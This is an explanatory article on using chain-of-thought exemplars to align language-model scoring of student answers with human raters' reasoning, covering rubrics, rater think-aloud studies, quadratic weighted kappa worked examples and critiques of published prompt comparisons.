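# Chain-of-thought exemplars for aligning a language model's scoring with human raters' reasoning, and where they fail

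## How a scored example with reasoning works in a prompt

A chain-of-thought exemplar, or CoT exemplar, is a worked example of marking. It contains an answer that a person has already scored, a short explanation of why it earned that score, and the score itself. People who want a large language model (a text-generating program such as GPT-4) to score a new answer can put a few of these examples before it in the prompt. They hope the model will then give the score a person would give, for the same reasons.

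This kind of scoring follows a rubric, the written criteria for each score. The people who apply it are called raters. With an analytic rubric, they score each criterion separately, such as whether a pupil has the facts right and whether the pupil explains them, while with a holistic rubric they give one overall score. Raters sometimes interpret a rubric differently, so a careful project has two of them score some of the same answers and discuss the differences.

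Testing bodies used computers for some scoring long before language models could do it. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, name the GRE, the TOEFL and the Advanced Placement exams among the users of automated scoring. In Australia, a technical report from NAP, the national assessment programme, compared an older kind of scoring engine with human readers on all ten criteria of a school writing test. Teachers want quick marks and comments on the short answers that pupils write during a unit. Developers of language models have far more outputs to judge than people could read, so many of them use another model, an "LLM judge", with written criteria that work much like a rubric.

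Asking the model for reasons is useful even when its scores are right. A pupil who gets only a score of 1 out of 2 does not know what to fix. Cohn, Hutchins and colleagues (2024) report in *A Chain-of-Thought Prompting Approach with LLMs for Evaluating Students' Formative Assessment Responses* that the science teachers they interviewed valued the model's explanations more as a guide to what a pupil should do next than as a way to hand out marks. Reasons also help the teacher find the cause of a bad score, which may be a vague rubric. A model that reaches the right score for the wrong reasons will stay right only as long as the wrong reasons and the right ones happen to occur together.

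### The prompt changes and the weights do not

A language model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on the text in its prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, usually on thousands of examples. In-context learning puts the examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so the examples have no effect on later prompts that omit them. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested this method in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They typically gave it between 10 and 100 demonstrations of a task, followed by a new case to complete. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with instructions alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with more.

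Whether this should be called "learning" is unsettled. Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave open whether the model picks up a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one it met in training. Cohn, T S and colleagues (2025), in *CoTAL*, a later project on classroom scoring, put the word in quotation marks because no weights change. The distinction matters for scoring because, if exemplars only direct the model to a familiar way of marking science answers, it may never pick up a rater's local convention, such as giving no credit for a true statement that does not address the question.

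Exemplars for maths problems had consisted of a question and its answer until Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added a chain of thought between the two, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that leads to the answer. They wrote eight such exemplars by hand and did no fine-tuning. When they moved the chain of thought after the answer, or replaced it with a row of dots, the large models did only about as well on grade-school word problems as with plain question-and-answer exemplars. This finding is the precedent for putting the reasons before the score in a scored example.

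A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that a model would often show its working without any exemplars if the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step". They compared four prompts on one OpenAI model, using GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. The model answered 10.4% of the problems correctly when given only the question, 15.6% with eight exemplars without working, 40.7% with the step-by-step phrase, and 48.7% with eight exemplars that included working. Models have long since surpassed these figures, but researchers went on to use all four types of prompt in scoring.

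In arithmetic exemplars, any correct working will do. Wei and colleagues had three people independently write the working for the same exemplars, and every version beat the plain exemplars by a wide margin. A scoring exemplar has to convey one particular reading of the rubric, and two careful raters can reach the same score from different readings. *Applying Large Language Models and Chain-of-Thought for Automatic Scoring* (Lee, Latif and colleagues, 2023) makes a related argument. Teachers write rubrics for individual questions, and those rubrics call for reasoning that is seldom in a model's training data. A chain of reasoning that the model generates itself may therefore not fit the rubric, which is a reason to have a person write it.

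### One answer under four prompts

In this invented example, a class has to explain why drops of water appear on the outside of a glass of iced water in a warm room. An answer earns one point for saying that the water was in the air as vapour, and another for saying that the vapour cooled at the glass and turned to liquid. One pupil writes, "The water was in the air and it made drops because the glass was there." A rater gives this answer 1 point. The pupil knows where the water came from but doesn't mention cooling.

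Two other answers already have scores and can serve as exemplars. "Vapour in the air touched the cold glass, cooled down and turned to liquid" scored 2, and "The ice melted and came through the glass" scored 0. Every prompt in the table includes the question, the rubric and the new answer.

| Prompt | What else goes in | What might come back |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | An instruction to score from 0 to 2 | "Score: 1. The pupil gives the source of the water but the explanation is incomplete." |
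| Zero-shot, step by step | The same instruction and "Let's think step by step" | A longer passage that goes through the physics, then the answer, then the rubric, and arrives at 1 |
| Label-only exemplars | The two earlier answers with their scores, 2 and 0 | "1" |
| CoT exemplars | The two earlier answers, each with a rater's reasoning and then its score | "The pupil writes 'the water was in the air', which meets the first criterion. The answer does not mention cooling, so it misses the second. Score: 1." |

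All four outputs give the same score by design, because an invented example cannot show which prompt scores more accurately. The table illustrates the form of the output, based on what Lee and colleagues observed when they gave GPT-4 real answers from middle-school pupils. Label-only exemplars produced only a category, while every other prompt, including the plain zero-shot one, also produced a reason. The zero-shot outputs were longer than those produced after CoT exemplars, which kept to the structure of the examples.

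The reasoning in the last row follows a template from Cohn and colleagues' 2024 classroom study, which gives evidence from the answer, then the rubric criterion, then the score. For the exemplar with a 2, a rater might write: "The pupil writes 'touched the cold glass, cooled down and turned to liquid'. The rubric gives one point for vapour in the air and one for cooling into liquid. The answer has both. Score: 2." For the exemplar with a 0, the evidence would be "came through the glass", which meets neither criterion. Quoting the answer ties the reasoning to the pupil's own words, so a teacher can check it quickly. With a holistic rubric, the pattern needs one more step. The raters in Lee and colleagues' exemplars noted the evidence for each component, or the lack of it, before choosing an overall category.

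Differences in rubrics and exemplars limit how far studies can be compared. Some prompts have a rubric without exemplars, or exemplars without a rubric. Lee and colleagues tested CoT exemplars both with and without a rubric, whereas Cohn and colleagues kept the rubric even in their zero-shot prompt. The number and choice of exemplars also vary widely. For a label-only comparison, *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (2025) used a rubric and ten randomly chosen responses from every score category, while Lee and colleagues used only four exemplars per task.

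### Three senses of alignment

A model's scoring can be "aligned" with a rater's in three senses, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

A model's scoring can align with a human rater's in three senses. In the simplest, the model's scores match the rater's over some set of answers. In the second, the reasons the model writes for a score resemble the rater's. In the most demanding, the same features of an answer determine both scores. Altered answers can test for this. Deleting the words about cooling from a full-mark answer about the iced glass should lower both scores by a point, while correcting its spelling should change neither.

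A model can match a rater's scores without following the rater's reasoning. In a made-up case, ten pupils answer the question about the glass. Every answer with a 2 contains the word "condensed", every answer with a 1 contains "air" but not "condensed", and the answers with a 0 contain neither. A model that looks only for those two words will match the rater on all ten. Then an eleventh pupil writes, "The ice condensed through the glass." The rater gives 0 and the model gives 2. A twelfth writes, "Moisture in the room got cold on the glass and went back to being liquid", which deserves a 2 and gets a 0. No one could have predicted these errors from the first ten scores. The model's rationales could have looked right too, if each one quoted the sentence with the keyword and cited the criterion about cooling.

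The case is exaggerated, but it resembles how some real scorers have worked. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) recounts that scoring programs before language models often relied on keyword overlap and answer length. In Cohn and colleagues' study, GPT-4 sometimes treated the word "because" as proof that a pupil was reasoning. The invented pupil's "because the glass was there" contains the word but explains nothing. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) ran a similar test on an earlier generation of essay scorers by altering answers. When up to a quarter of a response was changed, people took off about 3 to 4 points on a ten-point scale. The programs took off 2 points at most, and on some of the tests they added 1 point.

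A model can also match a rater's score without matching the rater's reasons. Hua and colleagues measured scores and rationales separately on thirty essays by students of Chinese, and the models' rationales were generally no closer to the rater's when the scores matched than when they differed by a point. Even in arithmetic, Wei and colleagues read fifty solutions with correct final answers and found two that were right by luck. Cohn and colleagues called it an open question whether written reasoning determines a score or merely accompanies it.

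### Measuring agreement on scores

The first sense is the easiest to measure, which is probably why most of the literature measures it. The usual statistic is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It was the most common index among the studies that *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) covered, and *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pooled 890 separate QWK results on just ten short-answer questions. QWK is meant to fix two faults of simple percentage agreement, which gives credit for chance matches and treats a near miss the same as a large one.

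In the standard definition, which *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) sets out in full,

$$\mathrm{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\text{observed penalty}}{\text{expected penalty}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \left(\frac{i-j}{k-1}\right)^2$$

Here O<sub>ij</sub> is the number of answers to which the rater gave score i and the model gave score j. E<sub>ij</sub> is the number we would expect if the two sets of scores were independent, and k is the number of possible scores. The weight w<sub>ij</sub> is the penalty for a single disagreement. Multiplying each O<sub>ij</sub> by its weight and adding up the results gives the observed penalty, and doing the same with each E<sub>ij</sub> gives the expected penalty. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, k is 3, so a match has a weight of 0, a one-point difference 1/4 and a two-point difference 1. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better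 than chance, and negative values are possible.

Take ten answers on which a rater and a model disagree twice, on the third and the seventh:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The observed table counts the pairs of scores. The expected counts, in brackets, come from the totals. For example, the rater gave three 0s and the model gave four 2s, so the expected count for that pair by chance is 3 × 4 / 10 = 1.2 answers.

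| | Model 0 | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 0 | 2 (0.6) | 1 (1.2) | 0 (1.2) |
| Rater 1 | 0 (0.8) | 3 (1.6) | 1 (1.6) |
| Rater 2 | 0 (0.6) | 0 (1.2) | 3 (1.2) |

The observed penalty is 0.5, from two one-point differences weighted 1/4 each. For the expected penalty, the four cells that are one point off add up to 4.8, which contributes 1.2 at a weight of 1/4. The two cells that are two points off count at full weight and contribute 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8. The expected penalty is therefore 3.0, and QWK is 1 − 0.5/3.0, or about 0.83.

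A quick way to check this is with an equivalent formula from *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation for RSMTool, a software package for evaluating automated scores. The formula divides twice the covariance of the two sets of scores by the sum of their variances and the squared difference of their means. Here that is 2 × 0.5 / (0.6 + 0.56 + 0.04), again 0.83.

With only ten answers, changing a single score can move QWK a long way. If the model gives the tenth answer 1 instead of 2, QWK falls to 0.73, and if it gives that answer 0, QWK falls to 0.50. If it had instead scored the third answer correctly and left the rest unchanged, QWK would have risen to 0.92. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, report 0.70 as an established minimum for accepting an automated scorer, and *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment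 Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) counts anything above 0.80 as strong agreement. By these thresholds, changing the tenth score from 2 to 0 takes the model from strong agreement to below the minimum.

Larger sets dampen this effect, but small size is not the only problem. Doewes and colleagues give an example with three answers in which two raters swap a 1 and a 2 and agree on the third. If they both give the third answer a 3, QWK is 0.50. If they both give it a 4, QWK is 0.78, although they agree and disagree on exactly the same answers. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, found that QWK could be unstable or misleading as dataset size, score range and the balance between scores varied, and they recommend other statistics. Doewes and colleagues ask only that researchers look at the full table of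 agreements before trusting QWK. Few tables in this field are large. On Hua and colleagues' thirty essays, the best model reached a QWK of 0.86 with one rater and 0.90 with the other, while the two raters reached 0.87 with each other. With so few essays, it would be rash to read anything into the order of those three figures.

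## Observation of human raters and comparison of their reasons with a model's

A CoT exemplar can convey a rater's reasoning only if somebody knows what it was. The easiest way to find out is to ask the rater afterwards, but researchers on examinations have mostly preferred to have raters "think aloud", saying whatever goes through their minds while they mark, and then to classify what they said. This field is called rater cognition. Bejar (2012), in *Rater Cognition*, connects it with validity, the question of whether a score means what people take it to mean.

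### How examiners mark

Some marking involves hardly any reasoning. In *A cognitive psychological exploration of the GCSE marking process*, Suto and Greatorex (2006) listened to six mathematics and six business studies examiners marking GCSE papers, which pupils in England and Wales take at about sixteen. They describe five marking strategies. In matching, an examiner compares a number or a word with the one in the mark scheme. In scanning, the examiner searches the answer for one detail. Both can be almost instant. One business studies examiner gave two marks on seeing the words "Rea Aitkin, chairman". Evaluating is slower, because the examiner has to work out what the pupil means and whether it is true. If an answer is unexpected, the examiner may need to scrutinise it, which means trying to reconstruct the pupil's line of thought. The fifth strategy deals with blank answers.

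Keyword matching is a fault in a scorer only if the rubric rewards something other than the keyword. In the question about the chairman, the name was the right answer, but in the invented question about the iced glass, the word "condensed" is only a sign that the pupil may have understood.

Suto and Greatorex suggest that some slow judgements become quick with practice, much as a chess master sees the strength of a position at a glance. The examiners they interviewed found this plausible, and several worried that some colleagues switched too early. A rater who has marked two hundred answers about the glass may recognise a 1 on sight. If a researcher then asks for the reasoning, the rater will have to construct it.

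Raters say more when they mark longer answers. Crisp (2007), in *Researching the judgement processes involved in A-level marking*, recorded six geography examiners as they marked short answers and essays. They typically read or paraphrased a passage and judged it before going on to the next, then weighed up the whole answer and decided on a mark. One examiner, marking an answer about Mexico City, consulted the mark scheme, noted that the answer explained only one area, called it "level 2" and "fairly general", gave it 5, and then repeated the point about one area to justify the mark. The examiners differed in how often they showed 31 of the 42 behaviours Crisp coded, but most of these differences had little effect on how well their marks agreed. Evidently, several chains of reasoning can lead to the same mark, and an exemplar records only one of them.

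Examiners also react to things that no mark scheme mentions. Crisp (2008), in *Do assessors pay attention to appropriate features of student work*, returned to the geography transcripts to see whether such reactions affected the marks. One examiner groaned, "oh no not the flippin' Italian dam again". Of 73 negative reactions of this kind during marking, 41 came with no evaluation of the work, and only 6 came with an overall evaluation. Those that accompanied an evaluation were usually responses to real weaknesses in the geography or in how the student had tackled the question. Crisp concludes that the geography, not the emotions, determined the marks. This is reassuring only about influences that examiners can put into words because, as Crisp acknowledges, people cannot report unconscious processes.

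### Reasons that come after the score

Lumley (2002), in *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, studied four experienced raters of an English test that the Australian government used in immigration decisions. The raters scored each text from 0 to 5 on task fulfilment, presentation, organisation and grammar. They seemed to follow the rubric closely, since 89% of the 3,747 comments they made while scoring concerned features named in the rubric.

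The raters first read the text and formed an impression. They then took the four categories in turn, looking for rubric wording that fitted, and sometimes reviewed the scores at the end. When the impression and the wording conflicted, they often followed the impression. One rater had a text that was very short but otherwise good. The rubric did not mention length, and the description of a 4 fitted the text quite well. The rater said, "I feel like I can't give it a four", looked for somewhere to take a point off, and eventually lowered the presentation score from 4 to 3, citing a couple of spelling errors. Lumley thought this looked like a feeble pretext, and concluded that raters used the rubric mainly to justify decisions they had reached in some less definite way.

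Lumley deliberately chose texts with surprising scores, so such conflicts are probably rarer in ordinary marking. They still matter for exemplars, because a model most needs guidance on difficult answers. A written rationale for the short text might have read "A couple of spelling errors. Presentation: 3." A model that learned from it would pick up a spelling rule that the rater did not really hold, and nothing about length.

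A rater can do this in good faith. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, they offer a plausible cause, and they are correct when it happens to be the real one. In one experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent and who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in another. Students who saw the cold version tended to find the accent irritating. They thought the accent had made them like the teacher less, when in fact disliking the teacher had made the accent irritate them. The case of Lumley's rater and the spelling errors looks very similar.

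K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the argument applies mainly to explanations people give afterwards. Someone who talks during a task can report what is in short-term memory, whereas someone who explains a finished decision has to infer the cause. Lumley's transcripts support the distinction, because they record the rater's unease about length, which a later rationale could easily have left out. Thinking aloud also doesn't seem to change the marks much. In a 2007 study, Crisp compared marks for a small number of scripts that examiners had marked both silently and aloud, and found little or no change.

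The reply works less well for quick judgements, which leave little in memory to report. Crisp's examiners sometimes did not voice their decision about a mark, especially on short answers. Some raters also find that talking makes them justify their scores more than they would in silence. Think-aloud records are therefore incomplete, though they still have an advantage over a rationale written after the score is fixed.

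The reasoning in a CoT exemplar is usually of that later kind, so it may teach a model how raters justify scores but not how they reach them. This is enough for some purposes. A school that wants consistent marks, for example, can use any rule that reliably leads to the agreed score, even if no rater thinks that way. It becomes a problem when the stated reason would not lead to the score by itself. One simple check would be to give a second rater the answer and the rationale without the score, and see whether that rater arrives at the same number.

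Perhaps no rationale, however carefully written, will be enough. *Mark My Words*, on marking in universities, quotes the view that core aspects of assessment are an applied skill that no written description can capture. If so, the scored answers in a prompt might convey something that the reasoning beside them omits. For example, several short texts scored 3 could suggest that length matters even if no rationale mentions it, but they could equally suggest that some irrelevant feature they share matters.

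### Whose reasoning an exemplar records

Lumley's raters also disagreed about what the rubric meant. One task asked candidates to describe the house they would like to win in a competition, and two wrote instead about why they deserved to win it. For task fulfilment, the first rater gave both texts a 1, saying that neither answered the question. The second rater also objected to their relevance but gave the first a 2 and the second a 3, apparently because the second was longer. The third rater did not comment on relevance, and the fourth objected only to the second text. The raters' training had covered this issue, and their notes encouraged them to be tolerant.

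To make an exemplar from either text, a project would first have to settle the question of relevance. The rationale would then record a negotiated consensus, which may not match what any of the four raters thought on first reading. Some projects seek out such disagreements and write exemplars from them. A project could instead take all its exemplars from one rater, but the model would then get only one person's reading of the rubric. *Rating scale impact on EFL essay marking* (Barkaoui, 2007) compared a holistic rubric with a multiple-trait one and found that the raters accounted for more of the variation in scores and decision-making than anything else in the study.

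Disagreement also limits what a model's agreement with a rater can show. Suppose that each rater's score consists of a judgement that all the raters share, with variance V, plus an independent error of the rater's own, with variance E. The correlation r between two raters, and the correlation between a rater and a model that always gives exactly the shared judgement, are then

$$r = \frac{V}{V+E}, \qquad \frac{V}{\sqrt{V\,(V+E)}} = \sqrt{r}$$

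Correlations between pairs of Lumley's raters ranged from 0.71 to 0.91. Under these assumptions, a model with no error of its own would correlate with a rater at between 0.84 and 0.95, so it would agree with each rater better than the raters agree with each other. A correlation reliably above that range would mean that the model was reproducing the rater's own errors. However, some of what the formula treats as error is a stable reading of the rubric, such as the first rater's strictness about relevance. A model could learn that strictness from the rater's exemplars, but this would be useful only if someone wanted it applied to everyone.

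### Seven models and one rater on thirty essays

Hua and colleagues compared scores and reasons on thirty essays, written in Chinese as replies to an email about climate change. The task came from the 2022 AP Chinese exam and was scored from 0 to 6. Two certified raters scored the replies, but only the first rater's rationales were available. The same rater set up seven models with a prompt that gave the scoring guidelines and sample answers at different score levels. The published prompt contains no reasoning about the samples, so the models in effect had label-only exemplars. The study shows how closely the models' reasons resembled a rater's without CoT exemplars, but not whether such exemplars would bring them closer.

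Hua and colleagues measured how similar two rationales were using Sentence-BERT, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They took the cosine of the angle between the two rationales' vectors, a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives the average similarity to the first rater's rationales, with the number of essays in brackets.

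| Model | QWK with first rater | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.45 (19) | 0.46 (11) | none |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.43 (16) | 0.48 (14) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.57 (18) | 0.62 (10) | 0.57 (2) |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.45 (14) | 0.58 (1) | not reported |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.66 | 0.60 (15) | 0.61 (11) | 0.52 (4) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.46 (14) | 0.54 (12) | 0.37 (4) |
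| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 (12) | 0.42 (12) | 0.39 (4) |

In Hua and colleagues' figures, six of the seven models gave rationales that were on average more similar to the rater's when the scores differed by a point than when they matched, although the gap is negligible for GPT-4o and rests on a single essay for Gemini 2.0. This contradicts the statement in their discussion that similarity was consistently higher when the scores matched. Similarity does fall when the scores differ by two points, but only fourteen pairs of rationales have scores that far apart. The models that scored most like the rater also did not give the most similar rationales. When scores matched, o1's rationales were the closest to the rater's on average and GPT-4's were the furthest, yet GPT-4 agreed with the rater's scores much better than o1 did.

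Individual essays varied more than the averages. Gemini 2.0 and the rater gave one essay the same score, apparently for different reasons, since the similarity between their rationales was only 0.20. The highest similarity in the study, 0.87, came from an essay on which o1 and the rater differed by a point despite what seem to be similar reasons. The data are not public, so other researchers cannot read these rationales to check.

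We can't settle the question from the numbers, partly because of how the team prepared the texts. They deleted all non-English characters, including any Chinese words that a rationale quoted from the essay as evidence. They also deleted common function words, using the list in the Natural Language Toolkit, a software package. Its standard English list includes "no" and "not", and without those words "does not address the topic" looks almost the same as "addresses the topic".

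The comparison also lacks a human baseline. The second rater's rationales were unavailable, so nobody knows how similar two human rationales for the same essay would be. If two certified raters would reach only 0.45, GPT-4o's rationales are about as close to a rater's as another rater's would be, but if they would reach 0.80, GPT-4o's are much further away. Comparing each model's rationale with the rater's rationale for a different essay would also help, because all the rationales discuss task completion, delivery and language use, and some similarity therefore comes from the rubric alone.

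Even with better preparation and a baseline, text similarity would still be a weak measure of reasons. In the invented exercise about the glass, one rationale might be "The pupil says the water was in the air but does not mention cooling" and another "The pupil mentions cooling but does not say the water was in the air". Both lead to a score of 1 and they share nearly all their words, but they credit different halves of the explanation. Two raters can also make the same point in words that hardly overlap. Similarity between two rationales also does not show whether either one determined its score.

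### Other ways to compare reasons

A more informative comparison would cover the faults identified in each rationale. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) partly makes this comparison. It uses 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in a second language. Human assessors scored the reviews on nine criteria and could add comments, and three models did the same task. A language model then listed every writing problem raised in each comment and recorded whether the comment pointed to a specific part of the essay, made a suggestion or supplied a correction. Two people coded samples by hand and mostly confirmed the automatic coding.

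The models always commented and always found a problem, while the assessors were free to say nothing. A rater's silence may mean that the work was fine or that the rater was tired, and the models' rationales contain no equivalent to compare it with. The assessors' scores nearly always agreed better with each other than with the models' scores, and the models agreed with each other better still. Agreement was poor on the use of connecting words, where the models' scores were consistently more than a point away from the human average. Lumley's raters had trouble with the same feature, because the rubric did not clearly cover texts that flowed well without explicit connectives and the raters had to decide for themselves.

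*LLM-Human Alignment in Evaluating Teacher Questioning Practices* (Hou, Fütterer and colleagues, 2025) compares the evidence that models and human raters selected to justify their ratings of how teachers question a class. Selected evidence is easier to compare than free prose because we can check whether two raters picked the same moment in the lesson. However, a rater may have looked for the evidence after deciding on the rating.

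Researchers can also ignore the stated reasons and estimate which features of the text go with higher scores. *Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association, did this for 16 features of 505 English essays by Chinese high-school students. Although the scores from Qwen, a Chinese language model, were highly consistent with the human scores overall, Qwen gave more weight to grammar, vocabulary and complex sentences, while the raters tolerated small errors and cared more about content and visual presentation. These weights are correlations, and a feature can predict a score without causing it, but they are still closer to the basis for the score than a comparison of rationales is.

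Human raters and models may also differ in how they treat length. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues tested GPT and Llama models without task-specific training and found that they tended to score short or underdeveloped essays higher than human raters did. Lumley's rater refused to give a short text a 4, even though the rubric seemed to allow it. A model that followed the rubric's wording might well have given the 4, and a rationale about spelling errors would not have taught it otherwise.

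## Controlled comparisons of prompts with and without reasoning

A researcher can test whether a rater's reasoning improves a model's scores by giving the model the same exemplars with and without the reasoning, and comparing how often its scores match the rater's. If the reasoning made no difference to the scores, it would be hard to argue that the model was using it, but better agreement would not prove that the model scored for the same reasons as the rater.

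Lee and colleagues compared prompts with and without reasoning in a 2023 preprint, which appeared in a journal in 2024. They ran six prompts on the same answers.

### Six prompts on six science questions

The answers came from American middle-school pupils, who described what heating and cooling do to particles. One item, H4_3, asks what happens to water vapour from a hot shower when it meets a cold mirror. The rubric has two components, the change from gas to liquid and the slowing of the particles that causes it. Answers with both components are rated Proficient, those with one are Developing, and those with neither are Beginning. Two other items have the same three categories, and the remaining three have only Proficient and Beginning.

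About 78% of the original answers to item H4_2 were rated Beginning, so a model that always chose that category would have looked quite accurate. Lee and colleagues therefore sampled similar numbers of answers from each category where they had enough, for a total of 1,650. GPT-4 scored every answer under every prompt, at a setting that removes nearly all randomness from its output.

The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 put in the same category as the raters did. "Rubric" here means both the rubric and the text of the question, because Lee and colleagues added or withheld them together.

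| Item (answers) | Zero-shot | Zero-shot, step by step | Zero-shot, step by step, rubric | Label-only exemplars | CoT exemplars | CoT exemplars, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1_2 (240) | 0.663 | 0.646 | 0.758 | 0.783 | 0.750 | 0.763 |
| J2_2 (240) | 0.642 | 0.642 | 0.846 | 0.796 | 0.838 | 0.879 |
| J6_2 (240) | 0.658 | 0.646 | 0.679 | 0.783 | 0.825 | 0.908 |
| H4_2 (310) | 0.361 | 0.371 | 0.594 | 0.558 | 0.577 | 0.545 |
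| H4_3 (360) | 0.472 | 0.511 | 0.633 | 0.592 | 0.681 | 0.667 |
| J6_3 (260) | 0.496 | 0.504 | 0.589 | 0.450 | 0.239 | 0.423 |
| Mean of items | 0.549 | 0.553 | 0.683 | 0.660 | 0.652 | 0.698 |

Adding reasoning to the exemplars did not improve mean accuracy, which was 0.660 with labels alone and 0.652 with reasoning. The prompts produced 1,070 and 1,065 correct answers, respectively.

Although mean accuracy did not rise, reasoning raised accuracy on four of the six items, including J6_2, where it went from 0.783 to 0.825. The largest gain was on H4_3, where the model scored 32 more answers correctly. It scored 8 fewer correctly on R1_2 and 55 fewer on J6_3, where accuracy fell from 0.450 to 0.239. Without J6_3, the mean would have risen from 0.702 to 0.734, and Lee and colleagues might have reported that reasoning helps.

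It is not clear what went wrong on J6_3. GPT-4 could have reached 0.462 on this item by labelling every answer Developing, so even the label-only prompt did badly. A breakdown by category ought to help, but the published one has errors. It gives an accuracy of 0.3417 on the twenty Proficient answers to J6_3, which no whole number of correct answers could produce. The Proficient and Beginning rows for H4_2 do not fit the case counts either. The H4_2 errors also weaken Lee and colleagues' explanation that the rubric helps by evening out accuracy across the categories, because one of their main illustrations comes from that item.

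The exemplars may have been at fault. Each item had a single set of four, so an item on which reasoning fails looks the same as an item whose four examples happened to be poor. Running several sets per item would have distinguished the two cases.

None of the prompts came close to the accuracies of 0.86 to 0.94 reached by scoring programs that an earlier team had trained on the full set of answers. The choice of model also mattered more than the reasoning did. With CoT exemplars and the rubric, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.633 and GPT-4 averaged 0.698. In one case, GPT-3.5 correctly wrote that an answer contained the only component J6_2 requires, but still rated the answer Beginning.

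### The missing prompt

The best mean, 0.698, came from CoT exemplars with the rubric. It is tempting to compare this with the 0.660 for label-only exemplars and credit the reasoning with the difference, but the better prompt also had the rubric and the question. Lee and colleagues did not run label-only exemplars with the rubric. If x is the accuracy that prompt would have reached, then

$$0.698 - 0.660 = (x - 0.660) + (0.698 - x)$$

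where the first bracket is the effect of the rubric and the second is the effect of the reasoning once the rubric is there. If x were 0.698, the reasoning would have contributed nothing. If x were 0.660, it would have contributed everything, and if x were 0.72, it would have made the scores worse. The zero-shot prompts have the same gap, since none of them had the rubric without "Let's think step by step".

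Lee and colleagues found that adding the rubric and the question to prompts that already had reasoning raised accuracy by 4.6 points with exemplars and by 13 points without. Adding reasoning to prompts that had no rubric changed accuracy by less than a point either way. They conclude that reasoning works only when it is paired with the rubric. That may be true, but testing it would require prompts with the rubric and no reasoning, which they did not include. Cohn and colleagues' classroom studies avoid this problem by keeping the rubric in every prompt.

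Another complication is that the reasoning contains much of the rubric. Even in the prompt without a rubric, the exemplars refer to "COMPONENT A" and "COMPONENT B" and explain how the two combine into a category. A capable model could reconstruct most of the rubric from four such examples, so the prompt is closer to a test of a rubric conveyed through examples than of reasoning by itself.

The reconstruction would not always match the original. In one exemplar for the question about the mirror, a pupil had written that the molecules were "moving faster as they are turning into a gas". The exemplar gives credit for Component A, citing "turning into a gas", although the rubric asks for a change from gas to liquid. The rater may have decided to accept any change of state, in which case the exemplar conveys something about the rater's reading that the rubric does not, as exemplars are meant to.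 Or the rater may have made a mistake, in which case the exemplar presents a wrong rule to the model as correct. Adding the rubric to these exemplars reduced the number of correct answers on H4_3 by five, which is too few to attribute to the conflict between exemplar and rubric.

### Scaffolded prompting

A prompt can also control the form of the reasoning without exemplars. *Achieving Human Level Partial Credit Grading of Written Responses* (Chen and Wan, 2024) does this with "scaffolded" chain of thought. For each criterion, the model must quote the rubric, quote the most relevant part of the answer or state that there is none, choose a set phrase for how well the two match, and then give a 1 or a 0. For the invented pupil who wrote that "the water was in the air", the output would quote the criterion about cooling, state that nothing in the answer is relevant, and give a 0.

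Chen and Wan tested this on 40 answers from a university physics exam. Students had to explain which of two swimmers would be faster at the bottom of frictionless slides of equal height, one straight and one curved. All 40 answers gave the wrong option but could earn partial credit for their reasoning on three criteria. Chen and Wan each marked the answers independently, then had GPT-3.5 mark them under three prompts. The table shows how often the marks matched on all three criteria.

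| Prompt | Match with first rater | Match with second rater |
|---|---|---|
| Short rubric, step-by-step reasoning | 55% | 50% |
| Detailed rubric, step-by-step reasoning | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed rubric, scaffold | 83% | 70% |

The two raters agreed on 75% of the answers. The last two prompts share a rubric and differ only in their reasoning instructions, so this design separates the rubric from the form of the reasoning better than Lee and colleagues' does. The scaffold accounts for most of the gain. Chen and Wan suggest that it works partly because it makes the model reason before it scores, which GPT-3.5 did not reliably do under the plain step-by-step instruction.

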